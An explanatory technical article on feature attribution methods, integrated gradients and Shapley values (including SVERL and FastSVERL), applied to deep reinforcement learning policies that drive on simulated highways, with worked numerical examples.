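# Feature attribution for deep reinforcement learning policies that drive on highways

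## How a learned highway driver decides and how attribution credits its inputs

Deep reinforcement learning trains a neural network to make decisions by trial and error. The network acts, usually in a simulator, and receives a number called the reward. A training algorithm then adjusts the network so that it collects more reward over time. Engineers have trained networks this way to choose when to accelerate, brake or change lanes on simulated highways. Training produces a long list of numerical weights, and nobody can tell from reading them why the car braked at a given moment. Feature attribution methods give a partial answer by dividing the network's output in one situation into shares, one for each input. An engineer can then see how much of a braking command comes from the gap to the car ahead and how much from, say, the car's own speed.

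### One highway scene

Many researchers train driving agents in a simulator called HighwayEnv. *BXRL* (Rachum, Amitai and colleagues, 2026) describes a version of its standard highway scenario that is small enough to write out in full. The network controls one car, the *ego vehicle*, on a four-lane road with fifty other cars ahead, all of which follow fixed driving rules. At each time step, the network picks one of five *actions*: LEFT, RIGHT, FASTER, SLOWER or IDLE, which keeps the current speed and lane.

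Picture the ego vehicle in the second lane from the right at 28 metres per second, with a car 30 metres ahead doing 22, and a free lane to the left. The network receives this situation as a table of five rows and five columns. One row describes the ego vehicle and the other four describe the four closest vehicles ahead. The columns hold a marker for whether the vehicle is present, its position along and across the road, and its velocity in those two directions. The neighbours' rows are relative to the ego vehicle, so the slower car appears as 30 metres ahead and 6 metres per second slower. Each of the 25 numbers is a *state feature*, and together they make up the *state*. (Strictly they are an observation, since the other forty-six cars are missing from them, but writers on driving agents mostly say "state" for both.)

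The *reward* at each step is

$$r_t = -\mathbb{1}[\text{collision}] + 0.4\,\tilde v_t + 0.1\,\tilde\ell_t$$

where $\tilde v_t$ rises from 0 at 20 metres per second or less to 1 at 30 or more, and $\tilde\ell_t$ rises from 0 in the leftmost lane to 1 in the rightmost. In the scene above the ego vehicle earns 0.32 for its speed and 0.067 for its lane, 0.387 in all.

Training aims at the *return*, the discounted sum of rewards from some moment on:

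$$G_t = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k r_{t+k}$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. The returns below are rough estimates for $\gamma = 0.9$ and one step per second, assuming that manoeuvres take no time and a crash ends the run. If the ego vehicle stays in its lane at full speed, it hits the slower car after five seconds, with a return of about 1.22. If it drops to 22 metres per second and follows, the return is about 1.47. If it moves left and keeps its speed, it loses a little lane reward, but the return is about 3.53.

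Overtaking scores by far the highest, while following and crashing score surprisingly close together. A similar pattern appeared in training. In the run that Rachum and colleagues report, the agent first learned to slow down and keep to the right, and its survival score rose from 0.04 to 0.85 over four million time steps. It then learned to speed up. Collisions became more frequent, but the extra speed reward more than outweighed them.

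The *policy*, here a neural network, maps each state to a choice of action. It is written $\pi(a \mid s)$, the probability of taking action $a$ in state $s$. A *value function* estimates the expected return, either from state $s$, written $V(s)$, or from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the policy afterwards, written $Q(s,a)$.

The reward formula has no term for the gap to the car ahead. If the trained policy uses that gap, it learned to do so because short gaps tended to lead to collisions. It may instead have learned a cruder rule, such as slowing down whenever any car is present. Two policies that earn similar returns could differ in this way, and attribution is one way to look for the difference.

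Other driving agents take different inputs, though the core inputs are much the same. In *Learning High-Level Decision Making with an Interaction-Aware Attention-Based Network in Autonomous Driving* (2026), which also uses HighwayEnv, the ego vehicle's state consists of two position values, two velocity values, and the cosine and sine of its heading. The network also receives the position, velocity and heading of neighbouring vehicles relative to the ego vehicle. Other designs add the car's own acceleration, its sideways offset from the lane centre, the speed limit and the last action taken. Some also encode each road marking by its type, curvature and distance from the car. Some networks work directly from camera images, where the input features are pixels.

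### The output that needs explaining

An attribution method explains one number at a time, and the kind of numbers a driving network outputs depends on the algorithm that trained it. Most work on highway agents uses one of three algorithms.

- A deep Q-network (DQN), in the design of *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013), has one output unit per action, and each unit gives the predicted value $Q(s,a)$ of its action.
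- A policy network trained by proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the algorithm that Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, introduced, gives a probability for each action, or, where the action is a continuous quantity such as acceleration, the mean of a Gaussian distribution from which the program draws the action.
- Deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), which Lillicrap, Hunt and colleagues (2015), in *Continuous control with deep reinforcement learning*, tried on more than twenty simulated physics tasks, car driving among them, yields a single continuous action with no randomness in it.

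DDPG trains two networks: an actor that maps the state to an action, and a critic that estimates the value of taking that action in that state (*Deep Reinforcement Learning in Applied Control*, 2025). An engineer can apply attribution to the actor to learn which inputs influenced the accelerator command, or to the critic to learn which influenced the predicted reward.

The distinction matters for DQN too. Suppose dense traffic lowers the predicted value of all five actions by the same amount. Traffic density then receives a large negative credit for $Q(s,\text{LEFT})$ but does not affect whether the car goes left. Explaining the choice means explaining a difference such as $Q(s,\text{LEFT}) - Q(s,\text{SLOWER})$. Rachum and colleagues recommend contrasts of this form for action probabilities, arguing that people who ask why something happened nearly always have an alternative in mind. The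 contrast requires no extra computation because both methods described below are linear in the function they explain, so an input's credit for the difference between two outputs is the difference between its credits for each output.

For PPO's action probabilities, each feature's credits across the five actions must also sum to zero, because the probabilities add up to 1 in every state and no feature gets credit for a constant total. If the gap ahead adds 0.3 to the probability of SLOWER, it subtracts a total of 0.3 from the probabilities of the other four actions.

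### Attributions and baselines

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the definition that most later work follows. For a network $F$ and an input $x = (x_1, \dots, x_n)$, an *attribution* is a list of $n$ numbers whose $i$-th entry is the contribution of $x_i$ to the output $F(x)$. This contribution is relative to a second input $x'$, the *baseline*.

They require a baseline because people assign blame by comparison. "The car braked because the gap was short" implies that it would not have braked with a longer gap or no car ahead. The baseline makes this comparison explicit. For networks that recognise objects in photographs, they suggest a black image, which contains no objects and produces an output close to zero.

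Driving has no standard neutral baseline equivalent to the black image. *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey by Sarpong and Commey (2026), lists the usual candidates: a vector of zeros, the average input, random inputs from the training data, or a reference built for the specific problem. For highway driving, that reference might be an empty road with the ego vehicle at the speed limit. A vector of zeros needs particular care because its meaning depends on how the engineers encoded the scene. A row of zeros can mean that no car is present if the encoding includes a presence marker. Otherwise, a relative position of zero puts the neighbouring car in the same spot as the ego vehicle, so the baseline represents a collision instead of a neutral scene.

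The sign of an attribution shows whether an input pushed the action up or down. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Longitudinal Control*, by Liessner, Dohmen and Wiering, gives an example from a DDPG agent that controls only a car's speed. Its action runs from −1, the hardest braking, to +1, full acceleration. At one point on a test drive the action was about 1.0. Starting from a reference output of 0.08, the attribution credited the current speed limit with +1.45, the car's own speed with −0.78, and the remaining inputs with small amounts. So the high limit pushed towards acceleration, while the car's current speed pushed against it. The absolute values alone would still show that the limit mattered most and the speed came second, but not that they pushed in opposite directions.

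The sizes of the credits mean something because of a property called *completeness*: the credits add up exactly to the output at the input minus the output at the baseline,

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} a_i = F(x) - F(x')$$

According to *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023), this property gives the magnitude and sign of an attribution their meaning. For example, a credit of +1.45 represents 1.45 units of the action. Attention weights, which some networks compute to set how much of each vehicle's encoding reaches the next layer, do not have this property.

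### One decision or many

Each attribution explains a single decision, but an engineer who wants to approve or reject a policy cares about thousands of them. The usual approach is to compute attributions for many states and then summarise them. *ReShap* (2026) follows this approach. Its procedure runs the trained policy, collects the states the policy visits, and computes for each state a vector with one Shapley value per feature.

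*Trustworthy and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Energy-Efficient Process Control* (2025) deals with industrial air compressors, but its three levels of explanation also apply to cars. Credits averaged over many inputs show which features matter in general. A scatter plot of a feature's credit against its value shows the shape of the relation, such as whether the gap's influence fades beyond a certain distance. A breakdown of one decision helps with debugging and odd cases.

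An input's average credit depends on how the credits are averaged and which states are sampled. If closing speed receives a credit of +0.2 in half the sampled states and −0.2 in the other half, its mean credit is zero, which would suggest that the policy ignores it, but its mean absolute credit is 0.2. If most of the sampled states are free road, the average credits for neighbouring cars will look small even if the policy reacts strongly when a neighbour cuts in.

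Rachum and colleagues think that both ends of this scale leave out specific behaviours that a user might want explained, such as tailgating. Among the papers covered by three earlier surveys of explainable reinforcement learning, they count 105 that explain single actions and 192 that explain whole policies, but they find no method that explains a behaviour the user chooses. They propose first turning the behaviour into a number. Tailgating, for instance, becomes the average probability of not choosing SLOWER over a fixed set of states in which the ego vehicle is close behind another car. Attribution could then divide that number among the input features. They describe how this would work but have not built it, so explanations of driving agents currently cover either single decisions or averages over many.

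### Integrated gradients

The gradient measures how fast the output changes when a feature changes slightly, so it misses a feature's influence where the output has gone flat. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as its input goes from 0 to 1 and then stays at 1. At an input of 2 the gradient is zero, so the input gets no credit, although nothing else could have raised the output. Similarly, when a driving policy is already braking as hard as it can, bringing the car ahead a metre closer changes nothing, so the gradient gives that car no credit for the braking.

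Their remedy, *integrated gradients*, collects gradients along the whole way from the baseline to the actual input. One draws a straight line between the two, averages the gradient along it, and multiplies by the distance that the feature has moved:

$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x_i') \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

The network receives the baseline at $\alpha = 0$, the real scene at $\alpha = 1$, and blends of the two in between, with every feature moved the same fraction of the way from its baseline value to its real value. Completeness follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus, since the small changes along a path add up to the total change between its ends.

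In practice, a program replaces the integral with a sum over evenly spaced points. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the sum within 5 per cent of the integral. They advise checking that the credits add up to the difference in output, which takes little computation and is worth doing every time.

The method requires only that gradients can flow through the network, which helps explain why it is still used on much larger driving systems. *TuringPAI* (2026) applies it to a model that plans a car's trajectory from seven camera views. In two left turns, one by day and one by night, the method credited broadly similar objects for two versions of the model, but for one version it placed more of the credit on those objects and less on sky, buildings and vegetation. This comparison was made by eye on a handful of scenes.

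### Shapley values

The other main method uses Shapley values, which Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 in cooperative game theory as a fair way to divide a joint payoff among players. Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, explain them with a parliament of 100 seats. Parties A and B hold 49 seats each, party C holds 2, and a vote needs a simple majority. Any two parties can pass a law together, but no party can do so alone. A party's Shapley value is the average change it makes on arrival when the parties join a coalition one at a time in random order. The second party to arrive turns failure into success, and each party is equally likely to arrive second, so each has a Shapley value of one third, including the party with two seats.

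For a network, the players are the features and the payoff is the output. Write $N$ for the set of all $n$ features and $v(S)$ for the output when only the features in the set $S$ are known. The Shapley value of feature $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n - |S| - 1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

The term in brackets is what feature $i$ adds when it joins the set $S$. The fraction in front is the probability that exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$ in a random ordering of the features. The whole expression is therefore the feature's average contribution over all orderings.

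A network cannot run with inputs missing, so computing $v(S)$ requires choosing what to feed in for the unknown features, and this choice has its own consequences for traffic scenes. The simplest option is to use their baseline values. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, call this method Baseline Shapley, and the worked example below uses it. Its credits again add up to the output minus the baseline output.

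Part of the method's appeal is a uniqueness theorem. Shapley proved that no other rule satisfies all four of these conditions: the credits add up to the total; players who always contribute equally receive equal credit; a player who never changes anything receives none; and credits are linear when two games are combined. The theorem applies once $v$ is fixed. Sundararajan and Najmi object that researchers fix $v$ in many different ways, get very different credits, and cite the same theorem for all of them.

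The formula also takes a lot of computation because it runs over every subset of features. For one decision, the 25-number highway state has $2^{25}$ subsets, about 33.6 million. Sarpong and Commey put the practical limit for exact computation at around 20 features. With more features, Shapley values can be estimated by sampling, for instance by averaging each feature's contribution over random orders. *SHAP*, which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in 2017, is a family of Shapley value estimators, some general and some tailored to particular kinds of model. SHAP values in studies of driving agents are estimates of Shapley values, often measured from an average output instead of the output at one chosen baseline.

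### A braking example

Suppose that a policy's braking demand follows a formula simple enough to work by hand:

$$f(c, k) = c\,k^2$$

Here $c$ is closeness to the car ahead, from 0 (no car in range) to 1 (touching), and $k$ is closing speed, from 0 (not gaining on it) to 1 (the fastest on the scale). At $c = 0.8$ and $k = 0.5$, the demand is $0.8 \times 0.25 = 0.2$. The attribution problem is to decide how much of that 0.2 to credit to each input.

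Take the baseline $(0, 0)$, an empty road, where the demand is zero. For integrated gradients, a point on the straight line is $(0.8\alpha,\ 0.5\alpha)$. The gradient with respect to $c$ is $k^2$, which is $0.25\alpha^2$ at that point, and the gradient with respect to $k$ is $2ck$, which is $0.8\alpha^2$. The integral of $\alpha^2$ from 0 to 1 is one third, so

$$\text{IG}_c = 0.8 \times \frac{0.25}{3} \approx 0.067, \qquad \text{IG}_k = 0.5 \times \frac{0.8}{3} \approx 0.133$$

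Closing speed gets twice the credit of closeness because it is squared in the formula. Multiplying the raw gradient at the final point by the feature values would have worked less well, because the resulting credits, 0.2 for closeness and 0.4 for closing speed, add up to three times the output.

The Shapley calculation has only two orders. If $c$ comes first, the demand stays at zero because $k$ is still zero, and $k$ is then credited with the full 0.2. If $k$ comes first, $c$ is credited with the full 0.2. Averaged over both orders, each feature gets 0.1, and the square has no effect on this split.

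Sundararajan and Najmi show how Shapley values and integrated gradients are related. They divide each feature's change from baseline to input into $m$ equal steps, treat every step as a separate player, and compute Shapley values for all of them. In the braking example, the total credit for closeness is $0.2\,(2m+1)/(6m)$. With one step this is 0.1, the ordinary Shapley value. It falls to 0.083 with two steps and 0.07 with ten, and approaches 0.067, the integrated gradients value, as $m$ grows. The methods differ because Shapley values switch each feature to its input value all at once, while integrated gradients changes all the features gradually together.

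Now change the baseline and leave the policy and the scene alone.

| Baseline $(c, k)$ | What it stands for | Change in demand | Integrated gradients: $c$, $k$ | Shapley: $c$, $k$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | Empty road | +0.2 | 0.067, 0.133 | 0.1, 0.1 |
| (0.8, 0) | Same gap, not closing | +0.2 | 0, 0.2 | 0, 0.2 |
| (0.4, 1.0) | A moment ago: further back, closing faster | −0.2 | 0.233, −0.433 | 0.25, −0.45 |

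With the baseline $(0.8, 0)$, closeness is the same in both scenes, so neither method gives it any credit and closing speed receives all 0.2. An engineer who concluded from this baseline that the policy ignores how close the car ahead is would be wrong, because the formula multiplies by closeness.

In the bottom row, the demand has fallen from 0.4 to 0.2, and the credits account for the fall. Closing speed now has a large negative credit because it is lower than in the baseline, even though a higher closing speed always means more braking in this formula. The negative sign is easy to misread as "this input makes the car brake less", which could lead someone to look for a fault in the driving policy that isn't there.

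Each row is correct for a different question. The top row shows why the car is braking when it would not be on an empty road, and the middle row shows why it brakes harder than it would at the same distance in steady traffic. Sarpong and Commey make the same point with the product $x_1 x_2$ at $(1, 1)$, where moving the baseline from $(0, 0)$ to $(1, 0)$ shifts integrated gradients from an even split to full credit for $x_2$. They conclude that every attribution method relies on assumptions. Whoever publishes the credits has to state both the baseline and the method, because both are part of the question.

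Even with the same baseline, attribution methods can divide credit differently, and the better choice depends on what an engineer wants to know. Suppose a car's target speed is the lower of two caps, one from the speed limit and one from the traffic ahead. Sundararajan and colleagues work through the same function, the minimum of two numbers, at values 1 and 3 with a baseline of zero. Integrated gradients give all the credit to the smaller number, which is the cap that sets the target speed. Shapley values give half to each, because the target would be zero if either cap were zero. (Sundararajan and Najmi print credits of 2.5 and −1.5 for a similar case with values 5 and 1, but their own formula gives one half each there too.) An engineer who wants to know which cap is holding the car back will prefer integrated gradients, while the even split is more useful for listing every input that could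 have stopped the car.

Attribution methods can disagree even when the function is not contrived. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. A study that finds a highway policy relies mainly on closing speed might well have ranked another input first with a different method or baseline.

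## Why explaining a driving policy differs from explaining a classifier

Most attribution methods were first developed for classifiers, such as networks that label photographs, and researchers later applied them to learned policies. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) reviews more than 250 papers, including some that borrow SHAP from work on classifiers. The arithmetic stays the same, because a policy is also a function from inputs to numbers, but the results are harder to interpret.

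A photograph of a dog has a correct label, so an engineer can ask which pixels helped the classifier get it right, but highway states have no such labels. Whether an action is good depends on the reward, what happens afterwards, and the discount factor. In the scene with the slower car ahead, moving left at once scored far better than staying in lane and crashing. With a discount factor of 0.3 instead of 0.9, staying in lane would score about 0.55 and moving left about 0.50, because the crash is five seconds away and would barely affect the score. Attribution can show which inputs pushed the network towards an action, but there is no label to check whether they pushed it towards the right one.

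A policy also produces its own data. A car that brakes now will have a longer gap a second later, and a policy that keeps long gaps rarely meets short ones, whereas a classifier's answer on one photograph doesn't affect the next photograph. Many attribution methods compare the current output with an average over typical inputs, which for driving depend on the policy. Two policies could respond identically to everything in a scene, yet these methods could credit its features differently because one policy usually drives in heavier traffic and is therefore compared with a different average.

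Successive states are also closely related. A ten-minute drive with ten decisions per second yields 6,000 states, but hundreds of them may show the same lorry from almost the same distance. The drive therefore provides less evidence about what the policy relies on than 6,000 independent states would.

The most important difference here is the training objective. Training a classifier pushes each output towards its label, so explaining an output is nearly the same task as explaining the classifier's success. Reinforcement learning maximises the return, so explaining a driving policy's action is a separate task from explaining its success. An input can determine which way the car turns without affecting the return.

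### A car at two junctions

Beechey and colleagues, the source of the parliament example, build their framework, Shapley Values for Explaining Reinforcement Learning (SVERL), around this gap. It separates three things to explain. *Behaviour* is the choice of action in a state. *Outcomes* are the consequences of that behaviour, in practice the expected return. *Predictions* are estimates of the return, made by the agent or by an observer. Each gets its own Shapley values, and only $v(S)$ in the Shapley formula changes between them.

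The running example is an automated car that meets a road sign at each of two junctions. The state has two features, the direction of the arrow and the distance to the destination. The first sign points right and shows 10 miles, the second points left and shows 2 miles, and the car follows both arrows. The reward is −1 for each turn and 10 for reaching the destination, with no discounting. Turning left at the first junction would also have led to the destination, by an equally long route. A wrong turn at the second junction takes the car off the map and ends the run.

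Explaining the right turn at the first junction requires an assumption about what the car would do if it could read only part of the sign. Beechey and colleagues compare two assumptions by treating them as two agents. Agent A follows the arrow if it is visible and otherwise picks a direction at random. Agent B turns right if it can read either the arrow or the 10 miles, and otherwise picks at random.

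For Agent A, the arrow raises the probability of turning right from 0.5 to 1 whether it becomes visible before or after the distance. Its Shapley value is therefore 0.5, and the distance gets 0. For Agent B, whichever feature becomes visible first raises the probability from 0.5 to 1, and the other adds nothing. Averaging over both orders gives each feature a Shapley value of 0.25.

Agents A and B drive identically when the whole sign is in view, so an observer could not tell them apart on the road. The credits differ only because the agents would act differently if part of the sign were missing, which never happens on the actual drive.

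To explain outcomes, SVERL measures how the expected return changes when the car has to choose with features missing in the state being explained, but has full information everywhere else. At the first junction, the return is 8 (two turns and the reward of 10) whichever features the car can read, because both directions lead to the destination equally fast. Both features therefore get zero credit for the outcome, even though the arrow determined which way the car turned.

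At the second junction, the return is 9 when the full sign is visible. When nothing is visible, the car turns correctly half the time, for a return of 9, and leaves the map half the time, for a return of −1, so the expected return drops to 4. The attribution divides this loss of 5 among the features. For Agent A, it assigns all 5 to the arrow, and for Agent B, it assigns 2.5 to each feature.

A prediction can use information that doesn't affect the drive. An observer who knows nothing about the car's position would guess a return of 8.5, the average of 8 and 9. Seeing either "10 miles" or the right-pointing arrow, which appears only at the first junction, would lower the guess to 8. The two features share this change equally, so each gets −0.25 at the first junction and, by the same reasoning, +0.25 at the second. The table lists the credits for Agent B.

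| What the credits explain | First junction: arrow, distance | Second junction: arrow, distance |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour (probability of the turn taken) | 0.25, 0.25 | 0.25, 0.25 |
| Outcome (expected return) | 0, 0 | 2.5, 2.5 |
| Prediction (estimated return) | −0.25, −0.25 | 0.25, 0.25 |

At the first junction, the same 10 miles counts in favour of the turn, does not affect the result, and lowers the forecast. A chart labelled only "the importance of distance" could refer to any of these three effects.

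### What credits for a value function explain

Many driving agents come with a trained value function, such as the critic in DDPG. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2023) shows why Shapley values computed for this function's output don't tell us which features help the car drive well.

In one of their examples, the best move from every square of a small grid is north. The return is 8 from the two squares in the lower row and 9 from the two in the upper row. An observer who knows neither coordinate predicts the average, 8.5. Learning that the agent is in the lower row reduces the prediction to 8, whether or not the observer also knows the horizontal coordinate, so the vertical coordinate gets a Shapley value of −0.5. Yet the vertical coordinate contributes nothing to the agent's performance, because an agent that knew neither coordinate would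 still go north and collect 8.

Attributing the value function can also give no credit to features that the agent needs. In noughts and crosses against a perfect opponent, an agent that plays perfectly always draws, so its value function is zero for every position and every square gets zero credit. In the position that Beechey and colleagues examine, the opponent is one move from winning, and the agent can work out where it must block only from the opponent's two marks. Shapley values for the outcome give those two squares the most credit.

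In both cases the calculation removes a feature from the value function's input, but the policy still receives it. The value function therefore estimates the return of a policy that has all its inputs, and the calculation misses any mistakes the policy would make without that feature.

On a highway, a critic will probably predict a lower return when a slow car is close ahead, and that car's row in the state will get negative credit. The negative sign means that such states tend to be worth less, not that the ego vehicle would do better without the row. Without that information, it might drive into the slow car.

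Crediting features for outcomes is difficult on a highway because hiding a feature for one decision may change very little. In the scene from the previous section, moving left at once gave a return of about 3.53. Suppose the policy holds its lane and speed whenever the slower car's row is missing. If the row is missing for only one second, the ego vehicle stays in its lane for that second and moves left when the row returns. Its return is about 3.57, slightly higher because it spent one more second in a lane with a better lane reward. By this measure, with all the other features known, the row contributes −0.03.

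In the 2023 paper, Beechey and colleagues also define a global version, which removes the feature from every state. In the highway scene, the ego vehicle would never detect the slower car and would hit it after five seconds, for a return of 1.22. Under this version, the slower car's row contributes 2.31. For a policy that decides every second or faster, the global version seems more informative, although it requires running the policy without the feature for whole drives.

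Information can also worsen a policy's performance when other information is missing. In a simulated taxi task from the same paper, knowing the passenger's destination before the pick-up lowers the expected return. When the destination is known but the passenger's location is missing, the taxi becomes more likely to set off for the destination without the passenger.

Beechey and colleagues list eleven earlier applications of Shapley values to reinforcement learning agents. Three explain the agent's predictions, in the form of a value function, and the other eight explain its behaviour, in the form of a policy. None explains outcomes. The eight include the speed controller of Liessner, Dohmen and Wiering, so its Shapley values explain why the car accelerated or braked, but not whether having a given input made it drive better. The list also includes two studies of traffic lights, one explaining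 action probabilities and the other a value function.

The distinction between explaining behaviour and explaining a prediction also applies to attribution methods other than Shapley values. Integrated gradients explain a PPO policy's behaviour when they are computed for its action probabilities. For a deep Q-network, attributions for a single output explain the predicted return of one action. The contrasts between actions described in the previous section help explain why the network selects one action over another.

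### Two ways to treat unknown features

Agents A and B came with rules for driving with part of the sign missing. A trained network has no such rules, because it needs a number for every input. One could train a new policy for each subset of features, but that policy would solve a different problem and might behave nothing like the original. One could also feed in a placeholder value for "unknown", but a network that never met the placeholder in training has no reason to treat it as missing information. SVERL instead averages the original policy's output over states that the policy visits. There are two ways to take that average:

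$$v_{\text{cond}}(S) = \mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[\pi(a \mid s') \;\big|\; s'_S = s_S\big], \qquad v_{\text{marg}}(S) = \mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[\pi(a \mid s_S,\, s'_{N \setminus S})\big]$$

Here $s$ is the state under explanation, $s'$ is a state drawn from those the policy visits, and the subscripts denote subsets of a state's features. The *conditional* treatment averages the policy's output over the visited states that match $s$ on the known features. The *marginal* treatment keeps the known features of $s$ and fills in the rest from a randomly drawn visited state, whether or not the two parts fit together. It amounts to computing Baseline Shapley with each visited state as the baseline and averaging the results.

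The marginal treatment often combines incompatible feature values. *Asymmetric Shapley values* (2019) gives an example from census data, where it can combine "never married" with "husband". *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) gives the example of a person under 16 with a driving licence.

Traffic scenes have many such constraints. Suppose the ego vehicle is known to be in the leftmost lane, but the sideways position of its nearest neighbour is unknown. The program draws the missing value from a moment when the ego vehicle was in the rightmost lane with a car one lane to its left. The combined scene has a car driving beyond the left edge of the road. Other draws could put two neighbours in the same spot, or give a speed to a vehicle marked as absent. Such scenes did not occur in training, so the network's output for them could be almost anything, yet these outputs are used in the Shapley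 calculation in the same way as all the others.

The conditional treatment avoids impossible scenes, but it can give credit to a feature that the policy ignores. Suppose that the policy in the junction example uses only the arrow. Under the conditional treatment, a distance of 10 miles occurs only with a right-pointing arrow, so the distance reveals the arrow. Each feature therefore gets a credit of 0.25, as for Agent B, even though the distance had no effect on the decision. Under the marginal treatment, the program draws the missing arrow at random from the two signs, so the arrow gets 0.5 and the distance gets 0, as for Agent A. To calculate these credits, the program has to query the policy about a sign that points left and shows 10 miles, which does not exist. This does no harm if the policy ignores the distance, but a neural network that takes in both features might respond to the non-existent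 sign in any way.

Researchers disagree about which fault is worse. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* recommends the marginal treatment for explaining a model and the conditional one for exploring relationships in the data. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) points out that marginal values help with debugging because they can show which of two closely correlated features a model uses, such as a person's weight or body mass index. Marginal values are also much easier to estimate.

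Beechey and colleagues prefer the conditional treatment. They prove that it gives the best approximation, by mean squared error, of the original policy's action probabilities when only the known features are available. They give less weight to the marginal treatment's main advantage, its guarantee of zero credit for unused features, because neural networks tend to use every input at least a little. *ReShap* also uses the conditional formula, because masking features can produce states unlike any the policy has encountered.

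The argument about small influences is not very convincing for an engineer who is debugging a highway policy. Faster cars usually keep longer gaps, so speed and gap are correlated, and the engineer wants to know which of them the network responds to. Marginal credits can separate the two if the substituted scenes are at least roughly plausible, but conditional credits cannot, however much the network's responses to speed and gap differ. Conditional credits are suited to measuring how much the decision could be guessed from each piece of information. Beechey and colleagues warn against reading their credits as causes, and suggest treating any causal explanation as a hypothesis to test separately.

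How clear users find an explanation doesn't help in choosing between the treatments. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026), an audit of several Shapley variants, found that analysts gave the highest clarity ratings to the variant that draws each missing feature separately from its own distribution. That variant produces even more impossible combinations of feature values than the ordinary marginal treatment.

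Most applied studies did not deliberately choose whether to treat features as independent. According to Beechey and colleagues, the popular SHAP software offered only approximations that assume independence, so earlier studies that used it to explain policies and value functions adopted the assumption without discussing it.

The conditional treatment also affects summaries of long drives. Beechey and colleagues prove that, for any action and any feature, the credits for behaviour average exactly zero over the states that the policy visits. This is because averaging a conditional expectation over all visited states gives the overall average, so every difference in the Shapley formula averages to zero. The cancellation shown for closing speed in the previous section therefore affects every feature, unless the engineer averages absolute credits or restricts the average to chosen states, such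 as those with a car close ahead.

### Explaining a continuous action

The policy gives each of HighwayEnv's five actions a probability, and SVERL explains those probabilities. Explaining the chosen action's numeric label would make no sense, because averages of these labels are meaningless. If LEFT is 0, IDLE is 1 and RIGHT is 2, a policy that chooses LEFT half the time and RIGHT half the time has an average label of 1, which stands for IDLE, an action it never chooses.

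An acceleration is a real quantity that can be averaged, but it raises another problem: when a policy draws its acceleration from a continuous distribution, the probability of any exact value is zero, so there is no probability to explain. For a policy that draws from a Gaussian distribution $\mathcal{N}(\mu(s), \sigma^2)$ with fixed variance, Beechey and colleagues explain the mean $\mu(s)$ instead. With some features unknown, the conditional version becomes

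$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[\mu(s') \;\big|\; s'_S = s_S\big]$$

and the Shapley values divide the difference between $\mu(s)$ and the policy's average commanded acceleration. If the mean in the present state is −2 metres per second squared and the average over all visited states is 0.5, the credits add up to −2.5. Liessner's speed controller fits this scheme as the special case with zero variance.

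An average over states can be an action that the policy would not take in any of them. Suppose the gap is unknown, and the policy commands −4 in half of the matching states and +2 in the other half. Then $v(S)$ is −1, which is gentle braking. This value is a reference point for the credits, not a prediction of how a car with a broken distance sensor would drive. Credits for the mean of the policy's action distribution also leave out its spread, so if the variance depends on the state, they cannot show which inputs make the acceleration more erratic.

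Beechey and colleagues give no worked example for continuous actions, because one would require estimating how often the policy visits each region of a continuous state space. Acceleration control on a real road involves continuous actions and states, so applying the framework to it is still theoretical.

### The cost of exact values and a learned shortcut

An exact SVERL explanation requires an average over all states for each of the $2^n$ subsets of features, so the amount of computation is proportional to $2^n$ times the number of states. In *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, Beechey and Şimşek (2025) test their faster method mainly on versions of Mastermind, a game of guessing a hidden code from clues. The smallest version has 8 features and 53 states, or about 13,600 combinations of subset and state. A version with 15 features and over 100,000 states has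 more than three billion combinations, which they consider the practical limit for exact explanations of behaviour and predictions. Explaining outcomes takes even more computation, because each combination requires calculating the return of a slightly different policy.

Their method, FastSVERL, trains neural networks to estimate the explanations. For behaviour it needs two networks besides the policy.

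The first network estimates $v(S)$. It receives a state in which an out-of-range value replaces the unknown features, and it is trained to predict the policy's action probability for the full state. It cannot match this target exactly, because many full states look the same once some features are masked. Under a squared-error loss, its optimal output is the average action probability over those states, which is the conditional $v(S)$. The placeholder works here because this network, unlike the policy, is trained on inputs that contain it.

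The other network receives a state and an action and outputs one credit $\hat\phi_i$ per feature. Its training minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\Big(v(S) - v(\emptyset) - \sum_{i \in S} \hat\phi_i\Big)^2\Big]$$

over visited states, actions and random subsets $S$, so that the credits of any group of features come as close as possible to what the group achieves together. If the program draws subsets of each size with the right frequency and the credits add up to the total change, the Shapley values are the unique solution. A final correction spreads any leftover difference equally over the features. After training, one pass through the network gives all the credits for any state, with no further sampling. Explaining outcomes takes an additional network, which estimates the return for any choice of state and hidden features.

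In the smallest Mastermind game, where exact values are available for comparison, all the networks reached a mean squared error below 0.01 over 20 runs. A mean squared error of 0.01 corresponds to a typical miss of 0.1, which would be large for a credit of 0.25. Errors also accumulated, since a network trained on another network's estimates was less accurate than one trained on exact values.

Beechey and Şimşek varied the number of dimensions and the side lengths of grid worlds to see how the amount of training needed grows. The number of training updates needed to reach a fixed error rose roughly polynomially with the number of states. For a given number of states, extra features made little difference, so the exponential growth with the number of features had largely disappeared.

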